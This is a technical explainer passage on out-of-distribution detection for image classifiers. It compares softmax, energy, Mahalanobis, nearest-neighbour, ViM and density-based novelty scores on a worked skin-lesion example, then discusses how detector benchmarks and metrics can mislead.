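The differences are easy to check by hand with a two-dimensional embedding. Suppose a classifier of moles and melanomas computes two numbers for each image, z₁ and z₂. z₁ measures the lesion's asymmetry and separates the classes, while z₂ measures how blue the image is and is unrelated to the diagnosis. Moles have a mean of (0, 0) and melanomas a mean of (4, 0), and the two are equally common. Each class follows a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in z₁ and only 0.04 in z₂, because nearly all the training images have the same colouring.

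There are two new images to score. Image P, at (0, 1), has the asymmetry of an average mole but is five standard deviations too blue. Image Q, at (2, 0), has a normal colour but lies halfway between the classes.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, based on the highest softmax probability:

S(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(y = k | x)

This score needs only the classifier's output. In the example, the best possible classifier has logits of 4 − 2z₁ for mole and 2z₁ − 4 for melanoma. Image P gets logits of 4 and −4, which give a 99.97% probability of mole and a novelty score of 0.0003. Image Q gets 50% for each class and a score of 0.5, the maximum with two classes. Neither logit depends on z₂, so P gets the same score as an average mole and would keep that score even if it were a hundred times bluer.

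The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

S(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

For example, the energy is −4.1 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 5.9 for logits of −6, −9 and −10. Energy can therefore help detect an image that produces weak evidence for every diagnosis. But cross-entropy doesn't train the network to produce weak evidence for unfamiliar images. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't even fix their overall level. Energy works only to the extent that unfamiliar images happen to produce smaller logits. In the example, the energy is −4.0 for both P and an average mole, and −0.7 for Q.

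### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score that uses the embedding directly. The method first runs the training images through the encoder and computes the mean embedding μₖ of each class. It then computes a single covariance matrix V for all classes, by averaging (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ over the training images, where μ is the mean of each image's own class. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding from class k is

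Mₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

and the novelty score is the distance from the nearest class, minₖ Mₖ(z).

In the example, z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each squared deviation by its variance and adds the results. Image P scores 0²/1 + 1²/0.04 = 25. Image Q is equally far from both classes and scores 2²/1 + 0 = 4. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images lies between 5 and 6, so the detector flags P and accepts Q.

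This score amounts to a generative classifier, although the encoder may be purely discriminative. If the embeddings of class k follow a Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance V, their log-density is −½Mₖ(z) plus a constant that is the same for every class. Multiplying the density by the frequency of the class, as Bayes' rule requires, and expanding the square gives the log of the product:

μₖᵀV⁻¹z − ½μₖᵀV⁻¹μₖ + log p(y = k) − ½zᵀV⁻¹z + constant

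The term −½zᵀV⁻¹z doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when softmax turns these values into probabilities. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) shows that the remaining terms, which are linear in z, match an ordinary softmax layer. For class k, the layer's weights are μₖᵀV⁻¹ and its added constant is −½μₖᵀV⁻¹μₖ + log p(y = k). The Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which is what separates P from an average mole. This term equals −12.5 for P and zero for a mole at the class mean.

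Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, so Lee and colleagues reasoned in reverse that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian. This motivates the assumption but doesn't prove it, because many other densities lead to the same classifier. For example, multiplying every class's density by the same function of z leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

As support, the paper reports that assigning each image to the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax on three image datasets. But comparing classes cancels the shared term again, so good accuracy doesn't show that the density is right. Kamoi and Kobayashi call a shared covariance implausible. The last layer compares embeddings largely by their direction, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin along its own line, and classes stretched in different directions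 can't have the same covariance.

The score still worked well. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for softmax. They also changed every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction reduces the distance, then recomputed the score. This separated the CIFAR-10 and SVHN images further and raised the AUROC to 98.3%, but they tuned ε on a sample that included SVHN images.

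### Directions that the classes share

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked which directions of the embedding explained this success. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and split its 512 embedding directions by how much the familiar images vary along them. A simple classifier using only the nine directions with the most variation reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. A classifier using the other 503 reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

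The Mahalanobis distance detected house numbers better on the other 503 directions, with an AUROC of 94.1%, than on the first nine, where it had 88.1%. It also did slightly better on the 503 than on all 512 together. Like the blueness of image P, the information in those 503 directions helped most with detection but was almost useless for classification.

If the classes matter so little, a single Gaussian for all training images should do. Kamoi and Kobayashi call this version the marginal Mahalanobis distance:

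M₀(z) = (z − μ₀)ᵀ V₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here μ₀ and V₀ are the mean and covariance of all training embeddings, regardless of class. The score that uses them detected SVHN with an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as the version with class means.

Near-OOD images can require the opposite. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100's 100 classes of everyday things and tested it on the ten different classes of CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images differed noticeably from the training images along the 120 most variable directions, but not along the rest. The marginal distance was close to chance, with an AUROC of 52.9%. The usual distance reached only 75%, because the many uninformative directions added noise to the sum.

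A simulation in the same paper shows how much the noise can impair detection. Its embeddings have 1,024 entries. Only the first separates the two classes, and the unfamiliar points lie eight standard deviations outside the nearest class mean in that entry. This adds 64 to their squared distance. But a familiar point's squared distance over all the entries is already about 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, so an extra 64 is often too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The AUROC was 83.1%, even though the first entry alone would have separated the points perfectly.

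The proposed remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the marginal distance:

S(z) = minₖ Mₖ(z) − M₀(z)

Along a direction in which the classes don't differ, the Gaussian for each class and the Gaussian for all images are nearly the same, so the two distances cancel. Up to a constant and a factor of two, the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the Gaussian for all images as the background model. The score separated the points perfectly in the simulation, and it raised the AUROC from 75% to 81% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Subtracting the background also helped when Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with small normalizing flows, raising the AUROC from 76.1% to 78.3%.

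In the skin example, the single Gaussian has a mean of (2, 0). Its variance along z₁ is 5, made up of 1 within the classes and 4 between them, and its variance along z₂ is still 0.04. For image P, M₀ is 2²/5 + 25 = 25.8, so the relative distance is 25 − 25.8 = −0.8. An average mole has the same relative distance, 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Image Q lies at the overall mean, where M₀ is zero, so its relative distance is 4 − 0 = 4. The relative distance flags Q and accepts P, the reverse of the plain distance.

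The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of novelty. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in general appearance, as images with a blue tint or a new stain might differ from familiar ones. A new class of everyday object looks much like the old ones but falls between or beyond them, as an unlisted disease might. Discarding the shared directions makes the unlisted disease easier to detect but the tint harder.

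The encoder also affects which directions are useful. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recomputed the distance with increasing numbers of directions for several pretrained encoders. Some encoders came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions. Others needed most of the directions, and one vision transformer did best when the distance used mainly low-variance directions.

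### Normalising the length of the embedding

The Mahalanobis distance can also fail because embeddings vary too much in length. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two vision transformers on NINCO, a set of photographs of classes not in ImageNet. The SwinV2 model classified ImageNet more accurately than the other model (87.1% against 84.5%) but had a worse FPR95 on NINCO (58.2% against 31.3%).

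If embeddings with about a thousand entries followed a Gaussian, images of one class would have embeddings of very similar length, because samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell. The lengths of the SwinV2 embeddings varied far more, both between and within classes. Images with longer embeddings got larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short embeddings, so the detector missed them. Plain black or single-coloured images are an extreme case, since they often activate the network only weakly.

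The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each embedding by its length before anything else:

u = z / ‖z‖

The method then uses u to compute the class means, the covariance and the distance. Müller and Hein measured how badly a shared covariance fits by calculating how far each class's variances depart from it. Normalising lowered this measure from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and left it at 0.05 for the other transformer. They report that normalising consistently improved detection on 44 models trained on ImageNet.

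An embedding's length can still carry useful information. Janiak and colleagues divided each embedding z by ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. Across 12 transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with β = 0 and 36.0% with β = 1, but normalising to unit length made detection worse for two of them. It raised the FPR95 of one, a large vision transformer, from 25.3% to 28.2%. Choosing β separately for each model lowered the average to 35.3%. The rule for choosing β uses only familiar images. It combines the number of directions in which neighbouring embeddings differ with how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. The average gain over β = 1 is small, so the rule may be most useful for avoiding normalisation where it does harm.

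### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the training embeddings and measures the distance from a new embedding to the kth closest:

S(z) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

Here u is the new embedding scaled to unit length, and u₍ₖ₎ is its kth nearest neighbour among the stored embeddings, which are also scaled to unit length. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on the embeddings' directions.

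The distance is a rough measure of density. If a ball of radius r around the new embedding contains k of the N training embeddings, the density is roughly k/(N·c·r^d), where d is the number of entries and c is a constant. A larger r means a lower density. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the score doesn't give extra weight to directions in which familiar images rarely vary, so it can miss a small but highly unusual change.

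With k = 1, a single mislabelled or damaged training image can make everything near it look familiar. A large k avoids this but penalises rare classes. If a disease has 20 training images and k is 50, the 50th neighbour always belongs to another class, so every patient with the disease looks somewhat novel. Ding and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 5,000 on ImageNet embeddings and chose 50. They note that finding the best k requires a calibration set and that the best k may change with the data or the encoder.

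The score also needs more memory than a Mahalanobis detector. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so storing a 768-entry embedding of each takes about 4 gigabytes. The class means and covariance for a Mahalanobis detector take about 5 megabytes. The difference would matter little to a hospital with a few thousand images, but the hospital might have privacy reasons not to keep embeddings of patients' images.

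### The residual and ViM

The residual score uses only directions in which familiar images vary little. The method finds the main directions of variation among the training embeddings, as in principal component analysis, and measures how much of a new embedding lies outside them:

r(z) = ‖P⊥(z − o)‖

P⊥ projects onto the remaining directions. The origin o is chosen to make the logits there as close to zero as possible, and computing it requires the classifier's last layer. Encoders trained without labels have no such layer, so Ding and colleagues set o to zero. On a supervised vision transformer, this change lowered the average AUROC only from 92.9% to 92.7%.

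If z₁ is the one main direction in the skin example, the origin is (2, 0) and the residual is the size of z₂, which is 1 for P and 0 for Q.

The number of directions to keep can't always carry over from one encoder to another. The official implementation doesn't define a number for embeddings with fewer than 512 entries. Ding and colleagues used an encoder whose embeddings have 384, so they had to keep the same proportion of directions as for a larger encoder. The smaller encoder turned out to work best with nearly all the directions kept.

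ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, treats αr(z) as the logit of an extra "none of these" class and uses that class's softmax probability as the novelty score:

S(x) = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)]

The constant α scales the residual so that, on average over the training images, the extra logit equals the highest real one. Rearranging the score shows that it ranks images by αr − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ), which is α times the residual plus the energy. In the example, α is about 25, so P gets 25 − 4 = 21 and Q gets 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. A familiar image with an average residual gets about 0, so ViM flags P but not Q. Q's energy is unusually high, but its residual of zero outweighs this.

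### Density models on embeddings

The Mahalanobis distance assumes a very simple density. A normalizing flow or diffusion model can learn a more complicated one, and the novelty score is then

S(z) = −log p(z)

A flow computes log p(z) as it does for pixels. For a diffusion model, let z(t) be the embedding's path to pure noise, from t = 0 to t = 1. Then

log p(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt

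Here v is the velocity along the path, its divergence ∇·v is the rate at which the surrounding space expands, and p₁ is the density of the noise. Computing the divergence exactly takes a separate derivative for each entry of the embedding, so Ding and colleagues estimate it from random directions.

The model takes little compute to train because embeddings are much smaller than images. Training for ImageNet took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the model then scored 1,500 embeddings a second. It doesn't need labels but can use them. Ding and colleagues also trained a version that estimates p(z | c), where c is the class that the classifier predicts. With a supervised vision transformer, this version lowered the average FPR95 from 22.8% to 17.1%.

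A density on embeddings can in principle fail in the same way as one on pixels, by giving an unfamiliar image a density that is too high. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, by Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), therefore uses a diffusion model to measure typicality instead:

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

Here s(z) is the gradient of the log-density, which the diffusion model learns, and κ(z) measures how sharply the log-density curves. For a standard Gaussian with d entries, s(z) is −z and κ(z) is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d. T is close to 1 for typical samples and 0 at the peak of the density. The method learns the usual range of T from familiar images and flags values above or below it.

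This score doesn't need labels, but it needs a noise level, the amount of noise at which the model evaluates s. Barkley and colleagues chose the level using one pair of familiar and unfamiliar collections and kept it for every later test. They report that a broad range of levels works about equally well. They also find that the choice between this score and a marginal Mahalanobis distance matters less as encoders become stronger.

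### The scores compared on one example

The table gives the scores for an average mole and the two new images. It omits Mahalanobis++ because the mean of the moles lies at the origin and so has no direction. For the same reason, the nearest-neighbour row uses ordinary distances. Its values are approximate and assume 1,000 training images per class and k = 50. The last row uses the true density, which a perfect flow or diffusion model would learn.

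| Novelty score | Average mole (0, 0) | P (0, 1): too blue | Q (2, 0): between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − highest softmax probability | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |
| Energy | −4.0 | −4.0 | −0.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.8 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis, squared | 0 | 25 | 4 |
| Marginal Mahalanobis, squared | 0.8 | 25.8 | 0 |
| Residual | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ViM, as α × residual + energy | −4 | 21 | −0.7 |
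| 50th nearest neighbour | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −log p(z) | 0.9 | 13.4 | 2.2 |

Softmax, energy and the relative Mahalanobis distance don't depend on the direction that the classes share, so they give P the same novelty score as an ordinary mole. The plain Mahalanobis distance and the residual include that direction and give P a much higher novelty score than Q. The marginal distance gives Q a lower novelty score than an average mole, because Q lies at the centre of the data as a whole.

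Even the true density gives Q only a modest score. About 13% of familiar images lie at least as far from their own class mean, so Q may be an ordinary lesion that is hard to classify. An unlisted disease could land at the same point, and no score computed from these two numbers could distinguish the two. In real embeddings, the terms for the shared directions don't cancel completely in the relative distance when classes differ slightly in every direction or the covariances contain errors.

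### Estimating the covariance from too few images

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix V, but medical image collections are often too small for that inverse to exist. After subtracting the class means, N training images from C classes can vary in at most N − C directions. With 500 images, five classes and 2,048-entry ResNet-50 embeddings, at least 1,553 directions have an estimated variance of exactly zero, so V has no inverse. A separate covariance matrix for each class would be even harder to estimate, since each would have about 2.1 million distinct entries, and this is one practical reason to share the matrix between classes.

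One solution is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and leaves the rest at zero. According to *Igeood* (2022), a paper on another family of detectors, the covariance in Lee and colleagues' method is often not full rank, so the calculation uses the pseudo-inverse. But the pseudo-inverse gives no weight to directions in which the training images never vary. If every training image in the skin example had z₂ = 0, z₂ would be dropped from the distance, and P would score zero despite being bluer than anything in the training set.

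Having more images than entries makes V invertible but does not guarantee that it is accurate. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many images as entries, the estimated variances range from about 0.09 to 2.9. Dividing by 0.09 instead of 1 makes a deviation count about 11 times as much as it should, so random errors in the estimate can dominate the score.

Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing V with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

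V_γ = (1 − γ)V + γvI

Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and γ is between 0 and 1. Barkley and colleagues do something similar by adding a small constant to every variance. Directions with no estimated variance then get a large but finite weight, so an image like P can still get a high novelty score.

The amount of shrinkage can change the ranking. In the skin example, v is 0.52. With γ = 0.1, P's score falls from 25 to 11.4 and Q's rises to 4.2. At γ = 0.35, both score 4.8. With γ = 1, the distance weights all directions equally, and Q scores 7.7 against 1.9 for P. Statisticians have formulas for the γ that gives the most accurate covariance estimate from familiar images, but that γ doesn't necessarily give the best detection.

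Error also arises because the encoder has usually been trained on the same images used to estimate the covariance. Training pulls the embeddings of these images towards their class means, so new images from familiar classes can lie further out than the covariance predicts. A threshold set on the training images would then flag too many of these new images as novel. Setting the threshold on held-out images avoids this.

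### Which layer to read

Earlier layers can contain information that later ones discard. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance at each block of a DenseNet, after averaging each feature map over the image. Earlier blocks often detected unfamiliar photographs better than the last one did. To use all of them, the researchers added up the scores:

S(x) = Σₗ αₗMₗ(x)

Mₗ is the distance from the nearest class at layer l. The weights αₗ come from a logistic regression fitted to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar validation images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, combining layers raised the ResNet's AUROC from 93.9% to 98.4%, and also changing the input pixels raised it to 99.1%.

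But a hospital wouldn't normally have examples of the images it wants to detect. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left this combination out of its comparisons for that reason, citing evidence that such tuning biases a detector towards the unfamiliar images in the validation set. Lee and colleagues tried replacing those images with familiar ones altered slightly to fool the classifier. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell only from 99.1% to 95.5%, but for the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, it fell from 98.2% to 82.3%. Their claim that the method keeps its performance without OOD examples is therefore too strong.

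In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose layers without such examples. They tested encoders trained in several ways, including with labels, by masking, and by matching images with captions. CLIP, the best-known encoder of the last kind, can classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". The researchers passed each layer's features through the network's final stage and used the highest softmax probability as the confidence.

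Most encoders did best with the final layer, and the few exceptions were small and inconsistent. Averaging the scores of the final layer and some earlier ones helped more, and the largest gains came from three to six well-chosen layers. CLIP benefited most, possibly because its layers differ more from each other but still tend to predict the same class. Supervised vision transformers hardly benefited. Adding too many layers could make detection worse, and the best combination varied between collections of familiar images.

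To choose a combination, the method computes its scores on unlabelled familiar images, sorts them into a histogram and calculates the entropy:

H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b

Here p_b is the share of images in bin b. The method picks the combination with the lowest entropy, which means that familiar images have similar scores. For one version of CLIP, this lowered the average FPR95 over four unfamiliar collections from 42.3% to 30.7%. On textures it fell from 57.3% to 25.5%, but on one collection of scenes it rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. Low entropy does not guarantee good detection, since a score that was the same for every image would have zero entropy and detect nothing.

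These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding about earlier layers, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues did not test distance scores, which compare an image's features at each layer with the training features from that layer. The network never learned to classify from its early features, so passing them through the final stage may produce poor probabilities even if the features differ clearly between familiar and unfamiliar images. Using an earlier layer therefore makes more sense with a distance score than with a softmax score, though the choice still needs testing for each encoder and kind of shift.

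### What each score needs

The available data often rule out some of these scores. An encoder trained without labels has no logits for the user's classes, so softmax, energy and ViM can't be used unless someone adds a classifier. In the table, "labels" refers only to the training images' class labels used to fit the score, not to those already used to train a classifier.

| Score | Labels | Logits | What it stores | OOD examples for tuning |
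|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | No | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Energy | No | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | No | Class means and one covariance | Only for layer weights or pixel changes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Yes | No | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | No |
| Mahalanobis++ | Yes | No | Class means and one covariance, from normalised embeddings | No |
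| Marginal Mahalanobis | No | No | One mean and one covariance | No |
| k-nearest neighbours | No | No | Training embeddings | Helpful for choosing k |
| Residual | No | Only for the origin | Main directions | Helpful for choosing the number of directions |
| ViM | No | Yes | Main directions, origin and α | Helpful for choosing the number of directions |
| Flow or diffusion log-density | Only for a version with classes | Only for a version with classes | A trained density model | No |

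## How should a detector be tested?

The same detector can have an AUROC near 100% on one test and near 50% on another, so any comparison of scores depends heavily on the test. Researchers must choose familiar images, unfamiliar images, tuning data, a measure and often a threshold. Several common choices have produced misleading results.

### Choosing the images

The ID set comes from the classifier's own data. Researchers use some of the images to train the classifier and fit the detector, and hold out others for the test. OOD images are harder to choose, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might receive. Researchers usually use whole datasets whose classes are not among the classifier's own. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the natural-image benchmark, near-OOD datasets differ from the ID set only in what the images show, while far-OOD datasets also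 look obviously different.

For a classifier of CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, as near-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in style. The far-OOD sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The team removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes because they overlapped with the CIFAR-10 classes. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for tuning, and took the Tiny ImageNet ones from 20 classes that don't appear in the test. They average near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, since a single average could hide a failure on the harder near-OOD images.

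Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, graded OOD datasets as near, middle or far by their distance from the ID set in CLIP's embeddings. Images of house numbers were graded middle for CIFAR-10 but far for Tiny ImageNet. This method is more systematic than grading by eye, but the grades depend on what CLIP encodes.

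Another option is to withhold classes from a single collection. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava did this in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* with eight types of breast tissue and nine types of colorectal tissue. They trained each classifier without two of the breast types or three of the colorectal ones, used images of the withheld types as OOD examples, and repeated this until every type had been withheld once. Muscle was a hard case because it has the same fibrous structure as the connective tissue around a tumour. They expected fat to be easy.

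Withholding some classes from training makes it clear which images are OOD, and those images usually come from the same laboratory and scanner as the training images. The design therefore suits the case of an unlisted disease. Zhang and colleagues object that splitting a collection leaves fewer classes on each side, which makes the task less realistic.

### Which images count as "positive"

Most measures come from tests designed to detect something, such as a disease, which is treated as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive because the detector is meant to find them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) treats ID images as positive. The AUROC is the same either way, but other measures can change drastically.

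In the earlier example, with ID scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and OOD scores of 0.5, 5, 6 and 7, the FPR95 was 25% with ID as the positive class. If OOD is the positive class, the detector must flag at least 95% of OOD images, which here means all four. The threshold then drops to 0.5, so the detector also flags every ID image and the FPR95 is 100%.

Which class a paper calls positive doesn't always determine how it calculates FPR95, so readers need to check the definition of the measure itself. For example, Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD images as positive but calculate FPR95 at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

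### When unfamiliar images are rare

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 10,000 images are OOD, and the detector has an FPR95 of 20%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, or 495, and catches 80 of the 100 OOD images. Only 80 of the 575 flagged images, or 14%, are actually OOD.

If half of the 10,000 images were OOD, the same detector would raise 250 false alarms and catch 4,000 OOD images, so 94% of its alarms would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases because neither depends on how common OOD images are.

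Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on the proportion of OOD images in the test set. Recall is the share of OOD images that the detector catches, 80% in this example. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the AUPR. A common way to calculate this area is to rank the images from most to least novel, record the precision at each OOD image, and average these values.

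If the ID scores are again 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the OOD scores are 3.5, 5, 6 and 7, the three highest-scoring images are all OOD, so the precision is 100% at each of them. The fourth OOD image comes after one ID image, so the precision there is 4/5. The AUPR is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4, or 95%. With ten copies of every ID image, the last OOD image comes after ten false alarms, so the precision there is 4/14 and the AUPR falls to 82%. The AUROC stays at 93.75%.

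Random scores give an AUPR about equal to the share of positive images, so two AUPRs are comparable only if the tests have the same mix of positive and negative images. Benchmarks rarely have a realistic mix. One of the near-OOD sets that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet has 49,000 images, against 45,000 ID images, so random scores would get an AUPR of about 52% on that test, compared with 1% in the hospital.

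The choice of positive class matters even more here. In the hospital example, the detector accepts 9,405 ID images and only 20 OOD ones, so its precision is 99.8% with ID as positive, compared with 14% with OOD as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues calculate the AUPR both ways and report the harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For a hospital deciding whether staff can keep up with the alarms, the useful version is the AUPR with OOD as positive, calculated at a realistic frequency of OOD images.

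The 95% in FPR95 is only a convention. A threshold that accepts 99% of familiar images would raise 99 false alarms in the example, and if it still caught 50 OOD images, about a third of the alarms would be correct. FPR95 also sets a new threshold for each test, based on the familiar images in that test. A hospital has to fix its threshold in advance, so a test should also report how many new familiar images a fixed threshold flags.

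### Counting the classifier's mistakes

AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR, as used for OOD detection, do not measure whether the classifier's answers are right. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a proposal by Jaeger and colleagues to evaluate misclassification detection and OOD detection together, as forms of failure detection, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Evaluating them together makes sense for medicine, since a wrong diagnosis can do the same harm whether the image was unfamiliar or difficult.

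To calculate the AURC, we sort the images from least to most suspicious and classify them in that order. Coverage is the share of images classified so far, and risk is the share of those that are misclassified. An image of an unlisted disease always counts as misclassified. The AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The table shows the calculation for five images.

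| Coverage | Latest answer | Risk | Wrong answers as a share of all five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | Wrong | 33.3% | 20% |
| 80% | Right | 25% | 20% |
| 100% | Wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 19.7% (AURC) | 16% (AUGRC) |

The last column gives a newer measure, the AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues introduced because they thought the AURC reflected overall performance poorly. It measures how often an image is both accepted and misclassified. If the first wrong answer is moved to the top of the list, the AURC jumps from 19.7% to 49.7%, because the only accepted answer at 20% coverage is wrong, while the AUGRC rises from 16% to 24%.

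Unlike AUROC, both measures account for how often the classifier is wrong. If one classifier makes ten times as many mistakes as another, their detectors can still have the same AUROC, but the AURC would be much higher for the worse classifier. A low AURC may therefore come from an accurate classifier rather than a good detector.

To compare detectors across classifiers, Oh and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio, which measures the share of the possible improvement over random referral that a detector's score achieves. A perfect score gets 100%, one no better than random gets zero, and one that refers mostly correct answers gets a negative value. They argue that AUROC and AUPR are biased for this purpose because both metrics depend on the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy still needs reporting alongside the ratio, since a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong could have a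 high ratio.

### OOD sets that contain familiar classes

A test is unfair if some of its OOD images show a class the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of the OOD sets commonly used for ImageNet in *In or Out?* (2023). They counted an image as ID if an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

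| OOD collection | Images that were really ID |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard (other ImageNet classes) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O (images that fool a classifier) | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps come from the class lists. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Comparing class names would find these overlaps but would miss incidental ones, such as a zebra among the photographs of striped textures or a plate next to a table knife.

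ID images in an OOD test set make every detector look worse than it is. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would accept about 54% of Species, because 57% of Species is ID. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6% with softmax confidence and by 33.2% with Mahalanobis distance.

The test also penalises better classifiers. In one photograph of an empty desert road, the vision transformer recognised a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, with high confidence. The test counted this as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, so the test credited it with detecting an OOD image.

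Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, short for No ImageNet Class Objects. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image themselves. They also made synthetic images that resemble no real photograph, to check for faults such as a broken camera. A surprising number of detectors did poorly on these, including some that did well on natural images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another hand-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

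Researchers still test on contaminated sets. Zhang and colleagues, for example, average the scores on SSB-hard and NINCO for their near-OOD result on ImageNet. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is indistinguishable from ID images, even the best possible detector would score an AUROC of about 79% on it, and its average with NINCO could not exceed 90%. The best near-OOD average they report, 82.2%, would then be within 8 points of the maximum.

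The ID set can be contaminated too. An earlier project relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 did show one of the 1,000 classes, and the annotators couldn't settle the remaining 980. A threshold that accepts 95% of the validation images flags the other 2,500. If those included all 655, about a quarter of the detections counted as false alarms would be correct.

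The 655 images became a separate, very hard OOD set. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 51% on it. For one of the strongest classifiers, the lowest FPR95 among 21 detectors was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. One possible reason is that these images came through the same process as the ID set, while OOD images from other collections differ slightly in style, which helps detectors. But ImageNet's human checkers had also wrongly accepted every one of them, so they are probably harder than the unfamiliar images a classifier would normally receive.

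### Resolution, tuning and easy tests

When familiar and unfamiliar images differ in resolution, a detector can succeed by measuring sharpness. Small familiar images, for example, look blurred next to larger originals once they are enlarged to fit the network. Resizing can also leave visible artefacts, which is why Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular collections of resized images. The 2026 comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier uses one of them, a resized version of LSUN.

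Barkley and colleagues reduce this problem by shrinking all the images to the lowest original resolution, 32 × 32 pixels in their tests, and then enlarging them to the size the encoder needs. Medical images can also contain clues to their source. Gutbrod and colleagues cropped the black borders from one set of surgical videos so that a detector couldn't use them. In practice, a black border might be a good sign that an image comes from elsewhere, but detecting it wouldn't show whether the detector recognises unfamiliar instruments.

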